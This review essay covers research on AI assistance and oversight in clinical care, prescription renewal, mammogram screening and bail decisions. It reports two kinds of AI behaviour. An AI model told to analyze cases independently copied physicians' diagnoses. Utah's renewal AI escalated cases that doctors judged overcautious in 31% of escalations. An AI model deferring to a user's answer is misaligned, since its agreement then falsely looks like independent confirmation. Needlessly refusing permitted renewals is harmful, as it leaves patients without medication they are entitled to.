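Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, studied AI second opinions at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. A community health worker interviewed each patient, drafted a care plan, got feedback from a language model and could then revise the draft. A physician then saw the same patient, made an independent plan and provided the actual treatment. The physician later rated the health worker's plans from before and after the feedback, without being told which was which. The researchers also offered laboratory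 tests for malaria, urinary tract infection and anemia to patients with relevant symptoms.

The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of the 660 patients and their diagnoses for 41%. They said the AI had helped them provide better care in 95% of visits. The physicians and the laboratory found much smaller effects.

| Problem in the care plan | First draft | After AI feedback | Effect |
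|---|---|---|---|
| Needed drug missing | 38.3% | 35.8% | Better |
| Care instructions missing | 41.1% | 38.9% | Better |
| Malaria test, no malaria found | 52.2% | 48.3% | Better |
| Diagnosis missing | 42.6% | 42.6% | None |
| Wrong or unnecessary drug | 20.8% | 21.2% | No clear change |
| Urine test, no infection found | 7.1% | 10.7% | Worse |
| Anemia test, no anemia found | 8.2% | 13.4% | Worse |

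The feedback helped most with omissions, such as a forgotten drug or missing instructions, but it didn't help health workers diagnose patients. The health workers added 27 anemia tests and 15 urine tests, and each group of tests found one new case. A urine test costs about 50 cents, so the extra urine tests might still be worthwhile. Treatment for the three conditions was no more accurate overall.

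Good advice can still lead to a bad revision. In one case, the AI advised a health worker to confirm malaria with a test before starting treatment. The health worker deleted the test from the plan and kept the drug, and the patient turned out to have malaria.

Health workers followed about a third of the AI's suggestions but barely distinguished good ones from bad ones. They accepted 37% of the suggestions that would have brought their plan closer to the physician's and 34% of those that would have moved it further away. In the arithmetic of disagreement, *a* is roughly 0.37 and *b* is roughly 0.34, which is close to accepting suggestions at random. The comparison treats the physician's plan as correct, which it won't always be, and another language model sorted the suggestions into the two groups.

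Academic physicians read the records of 59 of these patients, and the share of plans in which they found errors was 16 percentage points lower after the AI's feedback. The physicians who had met the same patients found a drop of 4 points, which could be chance. Much of the gap came from patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The academics may have better understood the long-term risks, or the physicians on site may have known that a patient was unlikely to keep up the treatment. Either way, the Nigerian result is a reason to be cautious about Penda's error rates, which also came from people reading records.

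### When the checker sees the first answer

In Penda's and Kano's clinics, the AI comments on what a clinician has already written. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared this order with its reverse. Seventy US physicians each received up to six written cases and a customized version of GPT-4. One group saw the AI's analysis before answering. The other answered first using ordinary references, then pasted the case and their answers into the AI and could revise those answers. In both groups, the AI could combine its analysis with the physician's and point out disagreements.

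Physicians who used the AI first scored 85%. Those who first answered on their own averaged 75% before using the AI and 82% after. The difference between 85% and 82% could be due to chance, although the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. In the other group, scores on that part rose in 52 cases and fell in 12 after physicians used the AI.

The AI was supposed to analyze each case independently before considering the physician's answers. To test whether it did, the researchers took 29 samples from each group, all from the same two written cases. When the AI had received the physician's answers, its own list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 14 of 29 samples (48%). When the researchers compared lists the AI had produced without seeing anyone's answers with the answers of physicians in the second group, the AI's list included all three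 diagnoses in only 1 of 29 (3%). This difference is too large to dismiss, even in a small sample.

*Anchoring* occurs when an early answer pulls a later judgment toward it. Here the physician's answer influenced the AI's, even though the AI was explicitly told to ignore it. This makes the AI's agreement less informative, but a doctor who gets a matching list may take it as independent confirmation.

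It can also create shared errors. In the earlier example, a person errs in 100 of 1,000 cases and an independent machine objects to 95 of those errors. Suppose the machine instead copies the person's answer in 45% of cases, about the difference between 48% and 3%. It would then object to only 52 of the 100 errors, and shared errors would rise from 5 to 48. If the person handled objections as well as before (*a* = 0.9, *b* = 0.1), 55 errors would remain instead of 19. The real effect is probably smaller, because the AI listed five diagnoses and could include the physician's three without preferring them.

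The obvious remedy is to collect the AI's answer before showing it the clinician's, and only then have it compare the two. Software can do this easily. But the AI will still depend on the clinician's description of the patient, so it can't consider a symptom the clinician never asks about.

Putting the AI first has the opposite risk, since the clinician may anchor on its answer. Anchoring may have raised the average score in this trial, because the AI alone scored 87% and the physicians 75%, but it would do harm in the cases the AI gets wrong. If the clinician and the AI each answer before seeing the other's view, neither can anchor, but the clinician has to do the full work on every case.

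### Telling clinicians who is responsible

Hospitals might hope that clinicians will check AI advice more carefully if they know they will be held responsible for the result. In *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, Liu and Wu (2026) randomly assigned Chinese physicians to four groups and analyzed results from 96 of them, 24 in each group. Each physician diagnosed ten written cases, saw advice from GPT-5.2 and could revise their answer if they disagreed with the advice.

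Physicians who read that they bore full responsibility got 59.6% of the final diagnoses right, almost the same as the 59.2% in a control group. Those who read that they shared responsibility equally got 49.6%, though this drop could be due to chance. Their confidence also matched their accuracy significantly less well than the control group's did. A fourth group, which received a reminder about responsibility when their diagnosis and the AI's differed, got 71.7% right, a clear improvement.

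Physicians in the equal-responsibility and reminder groups revised their answers about equally often, and more often than those in the other two groups. The groups were also similarly accurate before the advice. So the reminder seems to have helped physicians choose which advice to accept, rather than making them more or less willing to accept it.

It's less clear that responsibility was the reason, because Liu and Wu didn't measure how responsible the physicians felt, and any prompt to reconsider after a disagreement might have worked as well. A statement on a screen also puts none of the pressure of a malpractice suit on physicians. Clinicians who see such reminders every day may stop reading them, as some at Penda did with red alerts.

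### Does the clinician's final say lower accuracy?

In August 2026 the medical journal JAMA published *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an essay by the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors. They argue that once an AI is consistently better than doctors at a task, a doctor who corrects it is likely to make the results worse. They expect AI to be ready to do some, perhaps many, medical tasks alone by 2030. The American Medical Association disagrees, and its chief executive, John Whyte, told Axios that for now "physicians have to be in the loop" (*Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, 2026).

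Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) describes the essay's evidence, including a meta-analysis of human–AI experiments and research on experts' reluctance to accept a program's advice even when the program is more accurate. It also notes that one co-author runs an AI health company and another has investments in that company and OpenAI.

The logic is sound but limited. As the AI improves, it gives less bad advice for a doctor to block, so overruling it helps on balance only if the doctor makes fewer mistaken rejections.

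The Kenyan trial contains a rough test of this. Expert physicians reviewed 1,000 of AI Consult's red alerts and rated 918 as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, 40 as neutral and 42 as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians completely disregarded 232 of the 1,000. Even if these included all 82 that the experts didn't endorse, clinicians disregarded at least 150 good alerts and at most 42 bad ones. On these alerts, following the AI every time would probably have been better than letting clinicians choose.

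But red alerts appear only where the AI has found a serious problem, so they are weak evidence of how well it would do if it made every decision, including those where it gave a green check mark to a flawed plan.

Trials on written cases give the essay mixed support. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews an earlier trial in which physicians scored 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 92%. The physicians plainly failed to use what the model could offer. Everett and colleagues tested their customized system on the same cases, and physicians using it came much closer to the AI's own score. The remaining gap wasn't statistically significant. Some of the loss that the essay attributes to human oversight may therefore come from poorly designed software.

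Clinicians can also accept good advice from an AI without much harm. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) examined 736 answers from 46 dermatology physicians who used an AI called CORA. After seeing CORA's answers and sources, the physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong, which raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%.

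Critics of the essay reply that an AI working alone may lack information that a clinician gets from seeing the patient. The Nigerian researchers tested a version of this objection by giving the AI the physician's observations instead of the health worker's. Its advice on laboratory tests improved, but it still made more than one suggestion per patient that would have moved the plan further from the physician's. The physician's notes may also have been incomplete, so the result doesn't show how much the unrecorded information matters.

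Someone also has to feel the patient's abdomen and look in their ears. This is a good reason to keep a trained person in the room, but not necessarily to give that person the final say, since they could report their findings to an AI that decides. The case for giving a clinician the final say is stronger when an examination involves judgment that is hard to put into words.

The most persuasive reply is that the tests use written cases, which include the relevant findings, while a real clinician has to discover them. Everett and colleagues note that language models may also benefit from having trained on many texts in this format. By its own account, most of the essay's evidence comes from simulations. One exception is a 2023 trial in which people with type 2 diabetes adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI. They reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56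 under standard care. But adjusting insulin is a narrow task, with a blood sugar reading to guide each change.

In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji cites the Kenyan trial as a warning that better diagnoses and treatment plans on paper may not help patients. The warning is fair, but the trial can't settle the dispute because it was too small to detect a modest benefit and tested clinicians with AI rather than AI alone. Both African studies also used AI systems from early 2025, and newer models would probably give better advice. The essay's conclusion already looks plausible for some well-defined tasks. Researchers would have to compare AI-led and clinician-led care in real patients to establish it for ordinary clinic visits.

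### What happens to clinical skill

If clinicians lose skill by relying on AI, they also become worse at checking its advice and less able to take over when it fails. Lenharo (2026), in *Is AI ruining our skills?*, reports a survey in which 77% of US physicians worried about losing skills this way.

The best-known evidence that doctors may lose skill after working with AI comes from Polish doctors who perform colonoscopies, in which a camera searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. After their clinics introduced AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen, the doctors found adenomas in 22.4% of the procedures they did without it, down from 28.4% before. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists the objections. The study followed only 19 doctors, and the patients before and after differed in ways that affect how many adenomas there are to find. The researchers didn't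 report how long doctors spent looking. One would also expect a loss of skill to reduce the number of adenomas found per procedure and the detection of advanced growths, but neither fell significantly. The result justifies further investigation, but it is weaker evidence of lost skill than the records of baseball umpires.

Penda's clinicians may have learned from their AI. Among those with AI Consult, the share of visits in which a first entry triggered a red alert fell from 45% to 35% over the study, while among clinicians without it, the share stayed between 45% and 50%. Those with the tool may have become better clinicians or just learned what to write to avoid an alert. Nobody tested them with it switched off. A plausible reason for the contrast with colonoscopy is that Penda's clinicians, like baseball umpires under the challenge system, still make each decision before they see the AI's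 feedback, whereas in colonoscopy a marker on the screen can replace the doctor's own search.

Hospital leaders disagree about how much lost skill would matter. In *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026), Eric Poon of Duke Health said, "When the AI is not there, everybody is uncomfortable", and asked which skills doctors need to keep. Nabil Chehade, a surgeon at the MetroHealth System in Ohio, recalled worrying that colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery wouldn't know how to open an abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or 20 years later, he said, they no longer need to open it, because newer techniques can handle many of those complications. But the technology has to be available when the complication happens. AI Consult runs through a cloud service, so a Penda clinic that loses its connection has to rely on the clinical officer's own judgment.

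## AI that renews prescriptions and sorts mammograms

Penda's clinicians worked through every case themselves, using the AI for advice. A health system short of doctors may want to let a machine finish the easy cases while people handle the rest. Utah is testing this with prescription renewals. Sweden has tried a more cautious version in breast screening, where AI determines how many radiologists look at a mammogram.

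### How the Utah pilot works

In January 2026, Utah became the first US state to let an AI system take part in renewing prescriptions. The system belongs to Doctronic, which runs a medical chatbot and a telehealth service. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily suspend a rule for one company to gather evidence on whether the rule should change.

The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed despite the word "Draft" in its title. A patient proves their identity and uploads a photo of the pill bottle or its label. The software compares the photo with the patient's record at Surescripts, a network that tracks prescriptions. It then asks the patient whether the drug is working and if they have had any side effects, and asks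 about other medicines, allergies, recent illness and laboratory tests. If a renewal looks appropriate, the software prepares one for 30, 60 or 90 days.

About 190 drugs are eligible, including birth control and common treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes, depression and asthma. The list excludes injectable drugs and controlled substances such as opioids. The AI is not allowed to start a new drug or change a dose. After a limited number of renewals, the patient has to see a clinician.

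The AI must pass the case to a doctor if Surescripts shows a newer prescription with a different dose, if other information conflicts, if the case falls outside the guidelines, or if the patient's condition suggests the drug is causing problems. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a doctor at any point.

For the cases the AI approves, the doctor's role shrinks in three phases.

| Phase | Cases covered | What the doctor reviews | First decider |
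|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 patients | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy | Doctor |
| 2 | Next 1,000 patients | Every decision, afterward | AI |
| 3 | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month, afterward | AI |

The biggest change comes between phases 1 and 2, although a doctor reviews every case in both. In phase 1, the doctor must approve each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. In phase 2, the review comes afterward, so a doctor who disagrees has to undo a prescription that the patient may already have collected. That leaves the pharmacist as the last person who can stop a bad renewal before the patient takes the drug.

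Phase 3 is much better at measuring how often the AI errs than at protecting any particular patient. Suppose the AI handles 1,000 renewals a month and five are dangerous. A 10% random sample has about a 41% chance of including at least one of the five, and a 5% sample has about a 23% chance.

The state has since slowed the first step. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of drugs now moves to phase 2 separately, only after 250 prescriptions in that group and with the office's approval. Under the old rule, 250 renewals of mostly blood pressure pills could have led to unsupervised renewals of blood thinners.

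### Did doctors agree 91% or 97% of the time?

In May 2026, Utah published results from the first five months of its pilot. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a doctor, for example because the patient needed new lab work.

News reports give two figures, 91% and 97%, for how often doctors agreed with the AI's recommended renewals. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* explains the difference. The first doctor to review a recommendation agreed 91% of the time and wanted more information in the other 9%. A second doctor reviewed those cases and usually agreed with the renewal, so at least one doctor agreed with the AI in 97% of all cases.

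The 91% is the better measure, because the second review could only raise the score. No second doctor checked the renewals that the first had approved. Suppose a second doctor had reviewed all the recommendations and, like the first, objected to 9% of them. Both doctors objected to 3%, so the second would have objected to another 6% that the first had approved. Both would then have agreed with the AI in only 85% of cases.

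The choice of measure could decide whether a system advances. For its newer pilots, in which AI diagnoses and treats a few simple conditions, Utah requires at least 95% agreement between doctors and the AI before doctors stop approving prescriptions in advance. A system with Doctronic's results would fail that test if only the first doctor's judgment counted, but pass if a second doctor could overrule the first. Doctronic's own agreement with the state lists the rate as a benchmark but sets no minimum.

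The reviewers were also Doctronic's own physicians. Their answers help determine whether the company can move to the next phase, as it wants to, so the independent evaluation that the state has begun matters.

### Why agreement isn't accuracy

*Healthcare AI*, a set of slides the State of Utah prepared for its medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI about as often as they agreed with each other. That is encouraging, since no system can agree perfectly with doctors who disagree among themselves, but it doesn't establish that the AI is safe.

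The doctors judged each renewal from the information the AI had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention a recent hospital stay and the AI didn't ask, both could approve the same unsafe renewal, and their shared error would count as agreement. The doctors could also see the AI's recommendation, so automation bias may have raised the agreement rate further. A stronger test would have a separate clinician interview the patient and decide before seeing the AI's answer, much as the physicians in Kano did.

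Most renewals are also routine, which makes high agreement easy. If 98% of requests are safe to renew, a program that approves everything will agree with a perfect doctor 98% of the time and catch none of the unsafe ones. The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internists, raised a similar objection in a June letter, asking for evidence on whether the system misses significant problems, contributes to medication errors, or wrongly approves or denies refills.

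Detecting rare harms also takes large samples. Even if reviewers found no dangerous renewals among 250, the true rate could be as high as about 1.2%, or 12 patients in every 1,000, using the usual 95% confidence limit.

The state's other early evidence is limited but not alarming. About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page listed no reports of serious safety incidents, and Doctronic rated the risk in its disagreements with doctors as minor to moderate at worst. Outside testers had found weaknesses that someone could deliberately exploit. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits because it had scheduled most measurements of them for later phases.

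### The medical board asks for a suspension

On April 20, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The board had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. It argued that a refill is a clinical decision that requires someone to reassess the dose, look for side effects and interactions, and check that the drug still works. It warned that without this review, patients could stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

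The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) pointed out that a licensed physician was still reviewing every refill, and that medical professionals had vetted the plan before launch. It also noted that the board's role was advisory. So the board could object but couldn't stop the pilot, while the AI policy office could cancel it at any time.

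The state's answer reasonably defended phase 1 but did less to address phases 2 and 3, when the AI would act before a doctor reviewed its decision. The American College of Physicians opposed moving to those phases until independent evidence showed that doing so was safe. The office later set up a joint working group with the board.

In a May memo, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) made a better case for the pilot by comparing it with ordinary care. Doctors often approve refills from a queue without looking closely at recent tests, and Utah pharmacists can already give emergency refills of many drugs without the prescriber's permission. The memo cites an estimate that 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. For someone who would otherwise run out of blood pressure pills, an imperfect check may be better than a long wait for an appointment.

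But the memo also concedes that a patient's full medical history matters most in long-term illness, and Doctronic may have only pharmacy records and the patient's answers. It says the drug list excludes medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring, but it recommends laboratory tests for patients taking some of the listed drugs. For patients on blood thinners, it proposes regular physician visits and questions about bleeding before every refill, with any "yes" going to a doctor. The office also removed flecainide, a heart rhythm drug, and butalbital, a headache drug, from the list.

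Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) notes that doctors use an expiring prescription as a reason to get patients in for a checkup. Without that visit, an AI could renew every prescription correctly and still leave a patient's other problems undiscovered.

Responsibility is also unsettled. Every renewal carries a licensed physician's name, and the state's FAQ says the licensing standards for these physicians are "untouched". But in the signed agreement, the licensing division promises not to enforce several conduct rules against a doctor whose only role is to be the named prescriber. Patients can still sue, though Doctronic's terms of service tried to rule out malpractice claims and cap damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. The May memo called for removing those limits for renewals.

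Doctronic was still in phase 1 seven months into the pilot, according to Fierce Healthcare. In July, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the company expected to move to fully automated refills soon. The agreement's 12-month term ended in October 2026. The state's FAQ says the office decides whether to continue, but doesn't give the outcome or the current phase.

### Mammograms with one reader or two

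In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each screening mammogram. If either sees something suspicious, radiologists discuss the case and decide whether to recall the woman for more tests. Most women don't have cancer, so most of this work is two radiologists agreeing that an image is normal.

The MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to this standard method or to screening with AI. The AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read images that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score, and the AI marked suspicious areas on higher-risk images, but the radiologists alone decided whom to recall.

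Hernström and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Digital Health* (2025) that screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group, compared with 5.0 in the standard group. The AI group required 44% fewer readings (61,248 compared with 109,692). Its recall rate was only slightly higher, at 2.1% of women compared with 1.9%.

Finding more cancers isn't necessarily a benefit, because some grow so slowly that they would never cause harm. The trial therefore also counted *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose between a normal screening result and the next scheduled screening. These include cancers radiologists missed and fast-growing ones that weren't yet visible.

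Gommers and colleagues published the final results in *The Lancet* in January 2026.

| | With AI | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of these cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |

The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers set out to show that AI screening was no more than 20% worse, and they did, but they did not establish that it reduced interval cancers.

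Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, while interval cancers fell by only 11. The standard method might have found some of the remaining 65 or so at the next screening, when they were larger. Others may never have needed treatment. The percentage in the last row of the table can't separate these possibilities, since finding harmless cancers also raises it. Counting the cancers found in each group at the next round would help tell them apart. The saving in labor is much clearer, with no detectable rise in missed cancers.

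### Replacing a reader, or clearing images without one

In ScreenTrustCAD, a trial at a Stockholm hospital, two radiologists and an AI each read mammograms from 55,581 women, and radiologists discussed any case that at least one of the three had flagged. Dembrower and colleagues (2023) calculated that one radiologist plus AI would have found 261 cancers, two radiologists 250, and AI alone 246.

The trial could compare the readers precisely because they all saw the same women's images. But the radiologists knew that others were reading too, and a radiologist working only with a machine might become more or less careful.

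The radiologists who had the final say seemed to discount the AI's warnings. In a 2025 follow-up in *Radiology*, Dembrower and colleagues found that these radiologists recalled about 5% of women flagged only by the AI, compared with 14% of those flagged only by one radiologist. Among the women recalled, 22% of those flagged by the AI had cancer, compared with 3% of those flagged by a radiologist. Multiplying these rates gives a cancer diagnosis for about 1 in 100 women flagged only by the AI, roughly twice the rate for those flagged only by one radiologist. The radiologists with the final say may have filtered out the AI's false alarms well, or they may have also dismissed some real cancers.

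In both Swedish trials, a radiologist still looked at every image. In the AITIC trial in Córdoba, Spain, which reported results in 2026, AI alone cleared the images it rated as low risk, and radiologists read only the rest, with AI support. To compare the methods safely, the researchers also put the same images through ordinary double reading. The AI method cut the number of readings by almost two-thirds and found about 15% more cancers, but it recalled about 15% more women. Cancers that both methods missed would show up only later, so the result needs the same follow-up as MASAI.

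| Method | Who reads a low-risk image | Who decides on recall |
|---|---|---|
| Standard screening | Two radiologists | Radiologists |
| MASAI | One radiologist, who sees the AI's score | Radiologists |
| ScreenTrustCAD, with AI as second reader | One radiologist and the AI | Radiologists |
| AITIC | The AI alone | Radiologists |

### Which decisions a machine can make alone

Even in the Spanish trial, the AI could clear a woman but couldn't recall her. Similarly, in phases 2 and 3 of Utah's pilot, the AI can grant a renewal by itself, but requests it flags as medically doubtful go to a doctor. Some US states apply the same principle to insurance denials.

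This division saves labor, since most cases are routine, and it lets a human decide when the answer is likely to hurt someone. But a wrong answer can be more dangerous when it is favorable. Further tests will usually clear a healthy woman within weeks if radiologists wrongly recall her. When a machine wrongly clears a woman with cancer, nobody may notice until she has symptoms or returns for her next screening. She has no reason to complain, so the screening program has to look for such errors itself.

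A better rule considers how likely a mistake is and how much of the harm a reviewer could prevent. Let *p* be the chance that the machine's decision is harmful, *c* the chance that a reviewer would catch it, *H* the harm that catching it would prevent, and *K* the cost of the review. A human check is worthwhile when

*pcH* > *K*

For a review after the fact, *H* includes only the harm that the reviewer can still undo. Canceling an unnecessary allergy pill a day late does little harm, but a day may be too long to wait if a patient on a blood thinner has started bleeding internally. Utah's office follows roughly this logic when it demands more evidence for uses where mistakes are more serious and harder to reverse. The same logic is a reason to keep some drugs in phase 1 long after others have left it.

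The first Utah results also suggest that the AI most needs a human check when it refuses a renewal. Doctors considered 31% of its escalations overcautious. If its refusals had been final, about 87 patients out of 1,000 requests would have gone without a renewal that a doctor thought they could have. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. That would help many of those patients, but it would also reduce the number of cases doctors review, because a doctor sees every escalation but by phase 3 won't see most approvals.

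## Judges and algorithmic advice on bail and sentencing

If Utah's prescription AI wrongly refuses a renewal, a doctor can review the case and grant the renewal. A judge who wrongly jails someone before trial will probably never find out, because a defendant in jail cannot show that they would have come back to court and stayed out of trouble. Researchers have found partial ways around this problem, but their results look contradictory at first.

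### What a risk score predicts

After an arrest in the US, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. The judge can release the defendant on a promise to return, add conditions such as regular check-ins, demand money (*cash bail*) or order detention. In many courts the judge also receives a *pretrial risk score*, which estimates how likely the defendant is to miss a court date or get arrested again before trial.

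More than 40 counties use the Public Safety Assessment, which adds up points for nine factors, mostly about criminal history. Age is the only demographic factor; race and gender are left out. The judge sees two risk ratings from 1 to 6, one for missing court and one for a new arrest, plus a warning flag for violent crime. A second formula turns these into a recommendation.

Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, stresses the difference between an algorithm's prediction and its recommendation. A prediction ranks defendants by risk. To turn that into a recommendation, someone has to decide how much risk justifies jail, which is a value judgment. Both are advisory, and the judge has final authority.

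### What nobody can observe

Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 12 of the 80 miss court or are arrested again. An algorithm would also release 80, but it would jail ten of the people the judge released and release ten the judge jailed. Suppose court records show that four of the ten people it would jail missed court or were arrested again. The algorithm would have avoided those four cases, but nobody knows how the ten people the judge jailed would have behaved if released. The algorithm's total would be 8 if all ten had behaved well and 18 if none had, compared with the judge's 12.

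A judge's decisions determine which outcomes researchers can observe, which researchers call the *selective labels* problem. Almog and colleagues point out that tennis doesn't have this problem.

### Judges who override the score

Much of the case for machine authority over bail goes back to *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018), which estimated that letting an algorithm decide bail could cut the jail population by 42% without raising crime. But courts that adopted risk scores left judges in charge, so the effect in practice also depends on whether judges override the scores wisely.

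*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines bail decisions in a large mid-Atlantic city, where 62 judges handled 37,855 cases between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm recommended detention in about 16% of cases. Judges overrode 54% of those recommendations and 12% of the recommendations to release.

A judge might override the algorithm because they want to release more people in general, or because they think its recommendation is wrong for a particular defendant. To isolate the second reason, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the judge's release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they estimated how much misconduct would have followed if the 80% with the lowest scores had been released instead.

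To deal with selective labels, the researchers used the fact that judges worked in rotation and so saw similar defendants on average. If a judge releases nearly everyone below a certain score, researchers can see how that group behaves. They extrapolated from the more lenient judges to estimate what would have happened if everyone in the group had gone free. Without this step, the data would be consistent with anywhere from 0% to 98% of judges doing worse than the algorithm.

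"Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion", a study of bail decisions by Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang, found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. On average, misconduct among released defendants was 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%, higher than it would have been under the algorithm. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done better by choosing at random.

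The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues did, and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so their advantage probably came from information the algorithm didn't use. In a survey, they put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources when deciding whether to require money bail, while the weaker judges put far more weight on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also jailed more unrelated, low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which a defendant on pretrial release had been arrested for serious violence.

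A court can't reliably identify its best judges and let only them override the program, because the estimates for individual judges are mostly too imprecise. The method also assumes that judges are trying only to prevent misconduct, as the law in this city requires. Angelova and colleagues got similar results when they counted only violent crime or weighted offenses by their social cost, which makes it less likely that the weaker judges were pursuing a different goal.

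### A randomized trial in Wisconsin

In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers randomly chose the cases in which a judge would see the Public Safety Assessment. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analyzed 1,891 first arrests, about 40% of the cases enrolled in the trial. The judge could demand cash bail or release the person on a signature. An earlier version of the paper (Ben-Michael and colleagues, 2024) shows how often the judge and the assessment agreed.

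| | Judge without the score | Judge with the score |
|---|---|---|
| Both chose release | 54.1% | 57.3% |
| Both chose cash bail | 15.8% | 18.2% |
| Only the program chose cash bail | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Only the judge chose cash bail | 9.4% | 7.4% |

Seeing the score raised agreement by only about 5.6 percentage points, and the judge still went against the program in a quarter of cases.

Random assignment also helps with selective labels. In each group, let *T* be the number of defendants who would be arrested again if released. Nobody can observe *T*, but it should be about the same in two random groups of equal size. Let *B* be the number who got cash bail and *R* the number who were free on a signature and then got arrested. Of the *T* people who would be arrested again, *T* − *R* must have got cash bail. The number who got cash bail needlessly is therefore

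*B* − (*T* − *R*) = *B* − *T* + *R*

When the researchers subtract one group's number from the other's, *T* cancels out. They can then tell whether the score changed the number of errors without knowing how many errors there were.

The score did not significantly change the total number of errors, needless cash bail or releases that ended in a new arrest. The best rule the researchers found for when to show the score would have lowered the error rate by only about one percentage point.

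The trial had no group in which the algorithm decided alone, so the researchers could calculate only a range for how it would have compared with the judge. Across that whole range, the algorithm would have imposed more needless cash bail than the judge did. Letting it decide alone would have made no clear difference to the number of releases that ended in a new arrest. Llama 3, an open-source language model, was also harsher than the judge when it received the same facts as the score. That is weak evidence about today's AI, because the model is old and had little information.

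The judge was clearly better than the algorithm if needless cash bail does at least 1.78 times as much harm as a release that ends in a new arrest. At the lower ratios the researchers tried, the data didn't show which was better.

### Why the studies disagree

The studies differ most in how they treat an algorithm's harshness. In the mid-Atlantic city, the researchers made the algorithm release as many people as each judge did, so they tested only how well it ranked defendants. The Wisconsin study tested the algorithm's actual recommendations, which called for cash bail in 36.5% of the cases where the judge didn't see the score. The judge imposed it in 25.2% of those cases.

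The same algorithm could win one test and lose the other. Suppose that 250 of 1,000 defendants would be arrested again if released.

| | Cash bail | Needless cash bail | Released and arrested again | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 250 | 150 | 150 | 300 |
| Algorithm, at the judge's rate | 250 | 140 | 140 | 280 |
| Algorithm, at its own rate | 365 | 230 | 115 | 345 |

In this invented example, the algorithm ranks people better than the judge, but its designers set the cutoff so low that it makes more total errors than the judge. A county in this position should probably change the cutoff before giving up on the algorithm. If officials think a new arrest does much more harm than needless cash bail, they might keep the cutoff as it is.

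The studies also measured different things. Angelova and colleagues counted both missed court dates and new arrests, while the main Wisconsin results cover only new arrests. The Wisconsin study treated cash bail as the harsh decision even if the defendant paid and went home, but the mid-Atlantic study counted those defendants as released. The judges may also have differed in skill. A better algorithm probably doesn't explain the different results, since the mid-Atlantic city's simple points system predicted misconduct nearly as well as a more sophisticated program of the kind Kleinberg and colleagues built.

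### Who takes the blame for a release

In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre (2026) reviews the research and concludes that AI aids have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions. In Kentucky, though, a recommendation that contained almost no new information had a large effect.

Kentucky's judges decided bail by phone after a court employee described the case. From March 2011, the employee could also tell them whether a points system rated the defendant as low, moderate or high risk. In June, a new law recommended release without cash bail for anyone rated low or moderate risk, but the points system stayed the same. Judges could override the recommendation by giving a reason, which could be as brief as "flight risk".

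Lenient decisions rose by about 50% for low- and moderate-risk defendants compared with high-risk ones. The risk levels themselves may explain part of this rise, because the law also required judges to consider them, though Albright estimates that judges had already used them in about 80% of cases. After allowing for the remaining cases, the recommendation alone raised lenient decisions by 30–40% among defendants just below the high-risk cutoff. Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points for people with only minor charges and no risk factors, even though judges could hardly have learned anything new about them from a risk score.

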